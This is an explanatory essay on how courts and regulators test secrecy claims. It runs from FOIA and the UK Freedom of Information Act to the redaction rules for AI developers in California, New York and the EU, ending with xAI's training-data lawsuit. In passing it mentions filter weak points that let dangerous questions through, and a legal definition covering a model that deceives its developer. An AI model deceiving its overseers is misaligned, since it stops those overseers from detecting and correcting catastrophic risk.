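# Judging Claims That AI Safety or Security Requires Secrecy

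## Secrecy claims and the people who judge them

Companies that train advanced AI models publish reports on how they test those models and what they do to prevent misuse, but they also withhold a good deal. They sometimes give commercial reasons, and sometimes say that publication would be dangerous because a reader could use the information to break into the company's systems or hurt other people. Outsiders usually cannot check these claims. Governments have made similar claims about their own files for much longer, and many countries now have procedures for deciding when to believe them.

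Most of those procedures come from freedom-of-information laws, which give members of the public a right to request information held by a public body. The body must release the information unless an exemption applies. An exemption is a legal ground for withholding information, such as a danger to national security or the exposure of somebody's medical records. Under the UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a requester has a right to be told in writing whether the body holds the information, and then to receive it. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which appears in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, has nine exemptions, including those for classified defence material, trade secrets, personnel files and geological data about wells.

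A public body cannot always withhold information just because an exemption covers it. In most cases, a US agency must also foresee that release would harm the interest the exemption protects. Under many UK exemptions, the body must also weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in release.

### From request to ruling

A dispute starts when a public body refuses a request for information. In the US, an agency has twenty working days to decide on a request, with an extension in unusual circumstances, and it must give its reasons. Big agencies often run late. The Department of Justice says in its FOIA reference guide, updated in June 2026, that it sometimes cannot meet the deadline. Some parts of the department, including the FBI, receive tens of thousands of requests a year.

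The requester can next appeal inside the agency, and the law gives them at least ninety days to do so. At the Justice Department, an attorney in a separate office reviews the file and decides independently. An appeal is worth filing because a prompt, well-written one frees at least some more material more often than not, according to a handbook for requesters from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. That is a rule of thumb from people who file a lot of requests, not a measured success rate.

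Congress also set up a mediator for these disputes, the National Archives' *Office of Government Information Services (OGIS)*. OGIS describes itself as neutral, an advocate for the process and not for either party. It can issue advisory opinions and help the two sides compromise, but it cannot order an agency to release anything.

Only a court can force an agency to release records. A requester can sue in federal district court after losing the internal appeal or if the agency misses its deadlines. The judge decides the question afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency must justify its refusal. An official who defies the court's order can be punished for contempt. But UW Pressbooks' *Appeal process*, a university guide, describes litigation as expensive and laborious. The court can make the government pay the legal fees of a requester who substantially wins, even if the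 agency gives in before judgment, though this helps only people who could find a lawyer in the first place.

In the UK, a specialist regulator, the ICO, sits between the public body and the judges. Before complaining to the ICO, the requester normally asks the body to review its decision. The ICO's *Complaints (internal reviews)* explains that the law does not oblige a body to offer this review, though most do. The review should be a fresh decision, if possible by a more senior person who had no part in the refusal, and it should usually take no more than twenty working days. The ICO's *What to do if you are dissatisfied with the response* warns that a body could refuse a request for review that arrives after forty working days.

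The next step is a complaint to the regulator. This was a single official, the Information Commissioner, until 30 September 2026, when a board-led Information Commission took over with the same role and powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator rules by issuing a decision notice. Under section 50 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a notice that finds a wrongful refusal must set out what the body has to do and by when. In an undated guide for public bodies, the ICO said that about half of decision notices led to such orders. That figure covers only disputes that somebody pursued this far and that were not settled on the way, so it does not mean that half of all refusals are wrong. It does suggest that a body that wants to keep information secret is a poor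 final judge of its own claim.

Section 57 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lets either side appeal against the notice to a tribunal that is independent of the government. According to the government's guide, *Information rights*, the loser has 28 days to file, and the tribunal may ask to see the disputed information. Some requesters appeal without a lawyer. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the requester argued his own case by video before a judge and two other members, while the Cabinet Office sent counsel and the Commissioner did not appear.

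The first independent person to rule on a refusal to release information is, in the UK, an office that routinely handles such complaints and, in the US, a judge who also hears other kinds of cases, such as bankruptcies and drug trials. The British system is probably better for someone with no money.

### Arguing about a document only one side has read

In all these disputes, the party claiming secrecy knows what the secret is, and the requester has to argue for its release without having seen it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many FOIA cases, described this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). It wrote that the party with the most interest in disclosure is "at a loss to argue with desirable legal precision" for it. The trial court had ruled for the government based on a sworn statement that the documents were exempt, and the appeals court reversed. In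 *Susan D. Goland and Patricia B. Skidmore v. Central Intelligence Agency*, the D.C. Circuit quoted its earlier view that this ignorance "seriously distorts" the way the legal system settles arguments.

A judge in an ordinary lawsuit can decide whether a bridge was badly built without being an engineer, because each side hires engineers who challenge the other side's experts. This method fails when only one side can examine the evidence, as in a dispute over secret documents. The requester can argue little more than that the secrecy claim sounds exaggerated or that similar documents are already public. Sometimes the requester cannot even learn whether a document exists. UK law in some cases exempts public bodies from their duty to confirm or deny that they hold the information, and the US Justice Department will "neither confirm nor deny" that it has investigative files on a living third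 person in almost all cases where that person has not consented.

The adjudicator, meaning the judge, tribunal, commissioner or regulator who decides the dispute, can usually ask to read the document. Reading it shows what it contains, but the claimant's case depends on what somebody else could do with it. To judge that, an adjudicator would want to know who the likely attackers are, what they already have, and which missing piece the document would give them, but most judges know none of this.

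American courts have responded with deference, the practice of accepting the claimant's prediction of harm without testing it closely. In an older guide to the case law, the Department of Justice traces how the D.C. Circuit came to uphold national-security refusals wherever the agency's sworn statements were reasonably specific and there was no evidence of bad faith. The court reasoned that judges seldom know enough about national security to overrule the agency's specialists. This deference is in tension with the statute, which tells courts to decide afresh and gives the agency the burden of justifying its refusal. The text on govinfo requires courts to give substantial weight to an agency's word on narrow technical questions, such as whether a deletion can feasibly be marked where it occurs. It also mentions other matters on which courts give such weight, without naming them.

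*DC Circuit ponders courts role scrutinizing national security claims*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a hearing at which a government lawyer argued that the trial court had substituted its own judgment for the experts' when it ordered a document released. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, asked the lawyer, "Wouldn't deference cover 100 percent of the cases?" He also pointed out that in 1974 Congress had overridden President Ford's veto to require courts to scrutinise national-security claims, and that Ford's objections had resembled the lawyer's.

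Kavanaugh's question is worth continuing to ask, because judges' lack of expertise is a weaker reason to defer to officials than it seems. Judges who aren't surgeons or chemists rule on surgery and patents by having experts explain the subject to them. Officials who know the danger well may have little sense of what the public would gain from release, and they have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Still, the courts are right to worry, because a judge who is confident and wrong about a weapons document could do a lot of damage.

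### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose someone requests an engineer's report on a dam. If the adjudicator orders its release, the report might turn out to show a saboteur where to put the explosives. If the adjudicator upholds the refusal, the report might turn out to show that the dam was already cracking. A later court or a new minister can reverse a mistaken refusal by publishing the report, but nobody can call back the copies after a mistaken release.

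Because disclosure cannot be undone, the law gives bodies time to appeal. When the UK regulator orders a body to disclose, the deadline cannot fall before the time for appealing has run out, and if the body appeals, it need not release anything until the appeal is over. This rule is sensible, because irreversibility is a strong reason to keep a document closed while someone checks the secrecy claim, but a weak reason not to check it.

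Ending secrecy also does not always undo its harm. Publishing the dam report five years late does nothing for the people who lived downstream in the meantime. When the public needs the information for a decision it has to make soon, delay can do as much harm as permanent refusal.

The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. If a released document leads to an attack, the adjudicator will hear about it, but if a refusal hid something the public needed, the proof stays in the withheld file. An adjudicator who cares about reputation, as most people do, therefore has a reason to favour more secrecy than the law requires.

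### Trade secrets, security and hazards

AI developers give several kinds of reasons for secrecy that are easy to confuse. For example, a developer might test whether its newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, then publish the results with passages removed.

One missing passage describes how the company prepared the training data that made the model so good at biology. The company calls this a trade secret because rivals would copy the method. Another describes the filter that blocks dangerous questions and the kinds of phrasing that still get past it. The company makes a security claim about this passage, which is that disclosure would help someone attack its systems or defeat its safeguards. A third contains the test questions and the model's best answers, which a reader could follow as instructions. For this one the company makes a hazard claim, which is that the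 information would help readers do serious harm to the public.

Of these, only the trade secret comes with a settled legal definition. In US federal law it stands in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2021), and it takes in almost any form of business, scientific, technical or engineering information, provided that two conditions hold:

- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret;
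- the information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

*Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, divides the same test into three questions: whether the information is actually secret, whether the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and whether it has value from being secret. Taking a rival's product apart to see how it works is not an improper means of learning a secret, so a method that any competent competitor could readily recover that way is not a trade secret.

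Whether a training method is a trade secret is an ordinary question of fact. A court can look at who had access to the method, what employees signed, and whether a competitor had already published something similar. Danger to the public is not part of the test, so a soft drink recipe can be a trade secret, but a method for making nerve gas that anyone can look up in a library cannot.

Security and hazard claims are predictions, which makes them harder to test, and hazard claims are the harder of the two. A security claim concerns the company's own systems, which its engineers know better than anyone. It also tends to expire, because a description of a gap in a filter is much less useful to an attacker once the engineers have fixed the gap. A hazard claim depends on what people outside the company know and can do. The developer may understand its model very well and still be no better than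 an outside biologist at judging whether a given answer would help anyone make a weapon. If the answer gets out, the developer has no way to fix the problem.

The claims can overlap. A thief who used leaked security details to steal the model might then use it to hurt people. A company can also have one reason and give another. The training method in the example is worth money, and a developer could say that publishing it would help terrorists to avoid looking greedy. That might be true, but an adjudicator who accepts the hazard claim without asking about the commercial motive lets the company choose which test it has to pass.

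### Why the usual path rarely reaches an AI company

None of the above applies directly to most AI developers, because information laws bind public bodies. The UK Act covers the bodies on its official list, publicly owned companies, and anyone a minister designates. According to the Justice Department's guide, FOIA gives no access to the records of private businesses. FOIA does cover one private company, the railway operator Amtrak, according to a guide by the House Oversight Democrats.

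Freedom of information laws apply to private firms only in limited ways. A UK minister can designate a contractor that provides a public authority's services as subject to requests, after consulting it, so a company running an AI system for a ministry could in principle have to answer them. In the US, FOIA covers records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. A requester can also ask a federal agency for documents that a developer has given it. The agency can then invoke an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a judge reviewing that exemption may have to assess the company's claim to secrecy.

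A developer's duty to disclose may come from a statute written for AI, such as California's and New York's laws on the largest developers. It may also come from a lawsuit, in which a court can order a company to give documents to its opponent, often on condition that the opponent keeps them confidential, or from the company's own promise to publish its safety tests. If a developer bound only by its own promise publishes the report with half the pages blacked out, a reader who doubts the reasons for the redactions has no adjudicator to appeal to.

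## What AI disclosure laws let developers withhold

Since January 2026, California has required the biggest AI developers to publish documents about the most serious risks of their models. New York will impose much the same requirement from January 2027, and the EU has its own rules. Illinois also has a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The rules in California, New York and the EU all let developers withhold information, and they differ most in whether any official gets to read it.

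### California leaves it to the developer

California's law, SB 53, is reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework, meaning their written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

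A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the earlier example, a developer tested whether its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could probably black out all three sensitive passages: the training method as a trade secret, the weak points of its filter to protect cybersecurity or public safety, and the model's best answers to protect public safety.

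Under SB 53, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. The description only has to go as far as "the concerns that justify redaction" allow. Some such limit is unavoidable, because a full explanation can give away the secret. But the developer decides how much to leave out, and SB 53 doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so it is unclear whether a note reading "removed for public safety" would satisfy the law.

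The law does not require the developer to show the unredacted text to an official, and it gives no one a way to contest a redaction. Its only standard is that a redaction be "necessary", which it does not define. It does not specify how likely or how serious the harm must be, or provide for weighing that harm against the public's interest in reading the passage.

In theory, the state could still punish a bad redaction. California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document full of needless redactions arguably isn't one. But nobody in the office would have read the redacted passages unless an investigation or the lawsuit itself forced the developer to hand them over. The five-year rule helps because the evidence will still exist. However, whoever sues ordinarily has to prove the case,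 so the state would have to show that the redaction was unnecessary, whereas under FOIA the agency that wants secrecy has to justify it. Smaller frontier developers may redact too, and the law sets no penalty for them.

The Attorney General may be most likely to learn of an improper redaction from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report a suspected breach of its disclosure rules, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A safety researcher who knows what was redacted probably qualifies, but the company lawyer who made the redactions may have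 to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Developers give some information only to the state. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks they see in using their own models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but lawmakers switched to confidential filing.

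The public cannot get any of these filings, or the reports from employees, through California's public-records law. The legislature says they "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or interfere with the response to an incident. That justifies withholding some reports, but it is a poor reason to withhold all of them, including those that contain nothing dangerous. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report, but with only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

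### New York copied the clause and lost a safeguard

The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year rule. New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its freedom-of-information law. The drafters copied California's law so closely that the exemption for internal-use assessments refers to the wrong section of the New York act, though a court would probably overlook the error.

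New York nearly had a stronger law. As Hattingh (2025) pointed out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the bill as it stood in September 2025 would have let the state's attorney general and its homeland security division request the unredacted text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, and the amended version omits the officials' right to request the full text.

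New York's act is still tougher in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while California requires only a description of its approach, so a mostly redacted framework would be easier to challenge in New York. Fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. But the act rules out private lawsuits and, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes, has no whistleblower protections.

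The most important difference may be a power that New York's regulator has not yet used. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the cybersecurity of financial firms, and lets that office write rules. One rule it may consider would require developers to send it their frameworks. Since developers will already have redacted versions on their websites, the rule would be of little use unless it covered the full text. It could also open the frameworks to freedom-of-information requests, because the act's exemption from those requests does not mention frameworks. A developer would then have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets, which a court can review.

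### The EU shows the full text to a regulator

The EU separates what officials read from what the public reads. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that it meets these duties. A signatory must give its full safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also give the office a report on that model, with no redactions except those that a national security law requires. The report can be up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report immediately.

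For each relevant test, the model report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection keeps a company from picking only reassuring examples.

In return, officials owe the company confidentiality. Under *Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the general design as giving more sensitive information to narrower audiences.

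The public gets much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can skip the summary for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. It may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which the Code does not define and which probably covers more than trade secrets. The Code does not require signatories to mark or explain what they leave out, so a European reader may not know that something is missing.

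That reader has no procedure for contesting a removal either. She could ask the Commission for the full report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release. The AI Office is better placed to object because it can compare the two versions. Its powers to enforce the AI Act start in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could also frustrate the Act's separate openness requirements for high-risk AI systems by claiming that basic functions are proprietary.

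| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the unredacted text | Only the developer, unless the Attorney General forces it out | The same, unless the new office requires developers to send it | The AI Office |
| What the reader learns about a gap | Its character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | The same | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
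| Who may contest it | The Attorney General, by suing | The Attorney General, by suing | The AI Office; no procedure for the public |
| Standard | "Necessary" to protect a listed interest | The same | Protects safety or security measures, or sensitive commercial information |
| If it is unjustified | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, large developers only | No penalty in the Code; the Commission can fine breaches of the Act |

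### Leaving things out without redacting them

Developers can often withhold information without redacting anything. SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach a list of subjects and to summarize their risk assessments. A developer that would rather not discuss the weak points of its filter can leave them out of its summary. It then has no redaction to explain, and the five-year rule does not apply. If the omission made the summary seriously misleading, the summary could violate the law's ban on false or misleading statements, but that ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. The redaction clause therefore requires more of a developer that writes a detailed report and blacks out a few lines than of one that writes a vague report.

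This also makes the clause hard to study. SB 53 does not require anyone to collect or count redactions, so a researcher who wanted to know how often developers use the clause would have to check their published documents one at a time.

The law's definitions also let developers keep some incidents secret. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers a mistake. This may be because an event counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt, a catastrophic risk comes to pass, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe much more likely. A developer need not report a hack that does none of these, even confidentially, so it has no report to redact and does not have to justify keeping the hack secret.

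In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The allegations are about safeguards rather than redactions, but a lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents from the company, which SB 53 on its own does not. The lawsuit may therefore prove more useful than SB 53 for finding out what a published report left out.

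### Hattingh's criticism and his two proposals

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, wrote about bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan before any had become law. His main complaint was that developers could redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, with no process for anyone to verify or contest the redactions. That complaint applies more to New York's final act than to the draft he read.

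He worried about honest redactions as well as dishonest ones. Suppose a developer invents a very efficient test for dangerous abilities that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could black out the entire procedure and still comply fully with the law, but readers couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

Dishonest or lazy trade secret claims are easy to make because trade secret law covers so much. According to Hattingh, it could protect a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), the knowledge of which experiments failed, or even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues over it. Until then, a company loses little by treating a doubtful secret as a real one, and the AI laws effectively let it withhold the information on its own word.

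He thought the safeguards in the bills were weak. Officials in three of the states could ask for the unredacted text, but they had no duty to do so and no instructions about what to do with it. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have required a yearly outside audit. He called this the most promising mechanism, but doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes.

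His first proposal is a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact information as a trade secret if people needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact that information to protect public safety or national security, and could still withhold trade secrets that matter less to the public.

Hattingh's second proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way of telling the public what it needs to know. It would then publish the corrected document. A state could make the checks compulsory or optional, or give them to an independent body. He points out that federal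 rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge companies' secrecy claims.

He considers the exception more important, partly because it would give developers early warning. Courts treat trade secrets as property, and a company that has had good reason to expect secrecy may be able to block a stricter law later. xAI has already tried this argument against a separate California law on training data.

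The contest procedure would probably help today's readers more. Without it, developers would decide whether their own secrets were important enough to publish, and most would presumably decide they weren't. The procedure would give even the present standard some force, because someone other than the developer would decide what "necessary" means.

Neither proposal does much about hazard claims. A developer that could no longer call its test procedure a trade secret could make a hazard claim about it instead. The exception would not apply to that claim, and the challenge Hattingh sketches is to trade secrecy. An attorney general would also need biologists to test the new claim, and the proposal does not supply any.

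### The case for the present rules

The present rules take little work to follow. A developer writes a sentence or two about each redaction and keeps a file. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. A state that requires much more also risks losing the rules it has, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

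The commercial risk is real too, as Hattingh accepts. A rival that reads how a company trains or tests its models cannot unlearn it. There is also a security risk, because every office that holds the full text is another place it could be stolen from, and an emergency-services agency may not be well suited to protecting a list of phrases that get past a bioweapons filter.

These are good arguments against publishing everything, but they are weaker against showing the material to one official. An official bound to secrecy does not compete with the company, and a developer that has signed the EU's Code already sends the same kind of material to the AI Office, so showing it to a state regulator as well would add little burden. The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to choose the office carefully and limit the number of copies. Both states already limit who can read the internal-use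 summaries.

A better objection is that contesting redactions could make the published documents worse. If any redaction might lead to a hearing, a sensible company lawyer would advise leaving out anything the company would want to redact. Hattingh's plan would not prevent this, because it would leave developers largely free to choose what goes into a framework. The remedy would be a rule about how much detail a framework must contain. New York's "in detail" requirement is a start, and the state's new office has the power to define it.

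## Making the claimant explain what is withheld and why

California's and New York's laws don't specify how much a developer must explain when it blacks out a passage. American judges faced the same problem with government files in the 1970s. FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency, so the agency loses if it can't show that an exemption applies. But the statute didn't specify what the agency had to produce, and for several years agencies could withhold files while producing very little to justify it.

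### How the index began

Robert Vaughn, a law professor studying the Civil Service Commission, asked for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, claiming that the exemptions for internal personnel rules, internal memos and personal privacy all covered the reports. In court, its only evidence about their contents was a sworn statement from the director of the bureau that wrote them. He gave his opinion that the law let him withhold the reports, but described almost nothing in them.

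In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, the D.C. Circuit reversed the trial judge's ruling for the government, largely because such rulings gave agencies an incentive to withhold documents. An agency that refused a request faced, at worst, a lawsuit against someone who couldn't describe the documents, and the more pages it claimed were exempt, the harder they were for a judge to check. Releasing the documents could embarrass the agency and invite more requests. The judges called it "preposterous" to contend that all the information was equally exempt on all three grounds the government claimed.

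In Vaughn v. Rosen, the appeals court required the agency to divide the documents into manageable parts, mark the parts it wanted to withhold, and tie each one to an exemption and a reason. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. It let the two sides set aside whatever they agreed on, so the trial judge could rule on the rest item by item. Without it, he would have had to read hundreds of pages with nobody to argue the other side, even though Congress had given the government the job of justifying secrecy.

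The new rule was nearly unworkable for Vaughn's own request, which covered about 2,448 reports in seventeen filing cabinets. An official calculated that indexing them would take one person almost five years and cost $96,176. In 1974 the district court in Washington called this prohibitive and approved a shortcut the two sides had agreed on. The government would index nine sample reports, and the ruling on those would apply to all the others. With each sample, the government filed a table showing, by page, paragraph or sentence, what it wanted to withhold and why.

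Once the government had split up its claim, most of it failed. The judge rejected the personnel-rules exemption because the reports covered subjects like equal employment, not lunch hours or parking. The exemption for internal memos protected only the recommendations, a fairly small part of the reports. The government could also withhold criticism of officials identified by name or title, but it had to release the facts and the evaluations. It appealed and lost in 1975, when the D.C. Circuit found that the government had "sought to protect too much". Two of the government's sworn statements still did little more than assert that the exemptions applied.

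Vaughn received his first refusal in June 1972, so he waited about three years for reports on personnel management. Such a procedure would be of little use to someone who needs information for a decision this year, however fair the result.

### What an entry has to contain

The D.C. Circuit's *King v. Department of Justice* (1987) gives the clearest list of what an agency must explain. Cynthia King was writing a biography of her mother-in-law, Carol King, a civil rights lawyer whom the FBI had watched from 1941 until her death in 1952. The FBI gave Cynthia King 1,500 pages of a 1,665-page file, most of them with deletions. Next to each deletion it printed a four-character code that referred to an exemption, a category of classified information, and a stock description in a catalogue. An FBI agent told the court that this was "a vast improvement over previous formats", but the judges disagreed.

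The stock descriptions were so broad that a reader learned little more from them than from the words around the deletion. Where the FBI had withheld whole pages, there were no words around it. The catalogue also listed many kinds of possible damage for each category, without identifying which one a particular deletion would prevent. The court therefore set out what an agency's sworn statements must provide for each passage it withholds on national-security grounds:

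- the type of document and its place among the documents requested;
- the exemption claimed;
- a description of the passage that gives as much information as possible without defeating the exemption's purpose;
- an explanation of how the passage fits a category that the rules allow officials to classify;
- an explanation of how its disclosure would do the required degree of damage to national security.

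An agency may still use codes, or give one explanation for several deletions, if the explanation fits each of them. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Vaughn Indices*, an index can be a chart, a narrative or a simple sworn statement, and courts give no credit for length or elegance.

A judge can rule for the agency on its sworn statements alone, without reading the documents, if the statements are specific enough to show that the material logically falls within the exemption, no other evidence contradicts them, and there is no sign of bad faith. Statements that only repeat the words of the statute are not specific enough.

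Judges are supposed to defer to an agency on national security only after it has met this standard. In *King*, the trial judge accepted the FBI's view that the file was still sensitive, although everything in it was at least 35 years old. The FBI's own rules presumed that information about intelligence sources needed protection for up to twenty years, and the FBI hadn't explained why these pages needed longer. The appeals court found that the judge should not have simply deferred.

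But the court did not order the FBI to release anything. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could get a better explanation or read some of the pages himself. This is the usual result of a bad index, and it limits what the rule can do, because the main consequence for an agency that explains itself badly is delay, which the agency may want.

The court also accepted the same codes for deletions that protected people's privacy and confidential sources. This seems right, because if the FBI has removed a witness's name, a reader knows roughly what harm releasing it could do. But a reader can't guess what harm an intelligence report from the 1940s could still do, so the agency has to explain it. Hazard claims about AI are much closer to the case of the intelligence report.

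British law requires less detail than a Vaughn index but requires it sooner. Under section 17 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a public body that refuses a request must send the requester a notice naming the exemption and, unless the reason is obvious, explaining why it applies. If the body has to weigh the public interest, the notice must also give its reasons for favouring secrecy. The notice doesn't have to itemise what is withheld, and it can leave out any explanation that would itself reveal exempt information. US agencies must also give reasons when they refuse a request, but a requester has no right to a Vaughn index without going to court.

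### Where explanations fail

An agency with thousands of deletions to justify tends to reuse phrases. According to LLRX, a website for law librarians and lawyers, a large index is a huge strain on an agency's staff, which is why agencies ask to justify only a sample or to use codes. Requiring officials to swear to the statement deters lies, but it doesn't stop them from sincerely overrating a danger.

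Some entries would also give away the secret. The *Vaughn* judges expected that agencies could explain themselves without quoting much from the documents, and for personnel reports they were right. But if a police file contains a statement that an informant gave on the night of a robbery, an entry with the statement's date and length might be enough for the gang to work out who talked. Sometimes there is almost nothing to describe. A Department of Justice digest of rulings includes a case in which the disputed information was a single number, and the judge thought the requester would learn nothing useful from an index.

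An agency may leave out details that would reveal the secret, and only the agency knows which details those are. This is a serious weakness, because the more dangerous the information is said to be, the less the claimant has to explain. A claimant that exaggerates the danger therefore also gets an excuse for a vague entry.

The extreme case is a refusal to say whether a record exists. Lawyers call it a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later asked for records of the CIA's efforts to persuade news organisations not to report the operation, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

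In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit allowed an agency, in principle, to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, but required it to first explain the refusal publicly and in as much detail as possible. The agency therefore still has to prove that the existence of the records is itself a secret.

Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist can be reasonable. If the FBI refused to answer only when it had a file on somebody's neighbour, the refusal would reveal the file, so it has to refuse even when there is no file. But agencies also use this argument where it doesn't apply. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already discussed the strikes in public.

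AI developers rarely need a Glomar response, because they can simply leave a subject out of their safety reports.

### xAI's training data

A developer's claim to secrecy has had one prominent test in court, in *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, arguing that a state law was unconstitutional. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case went on. To get one, it had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Nobody had requested a document from xAI, and the judge wasn't deciding whether to release one.

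AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop them. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. Unlike SB 53, it has no clause letting developers redact trade secrets.

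xAI's main argument was about property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can count as property. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods were trade secrets, which publication would destroy. It also argued that consumers would learn nothing useful, since they care about how a model performs, while rivals would learn which data they were missing.

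xAI gave sworn evidence about how carefully it guards this information. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, for example, and can open only the datasets they need. Its motion was much vaguer about what the information was. To show why sources matter, the motion gave the example of some developers training a legal model on court websites while others also use Justia, a free legal database. That example could apply to any AI company, and xAI did not claim to have done this itself.

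Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" kept him from ruling in its favour at that stage. A company has to identify its trade secret specifically enough to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way.

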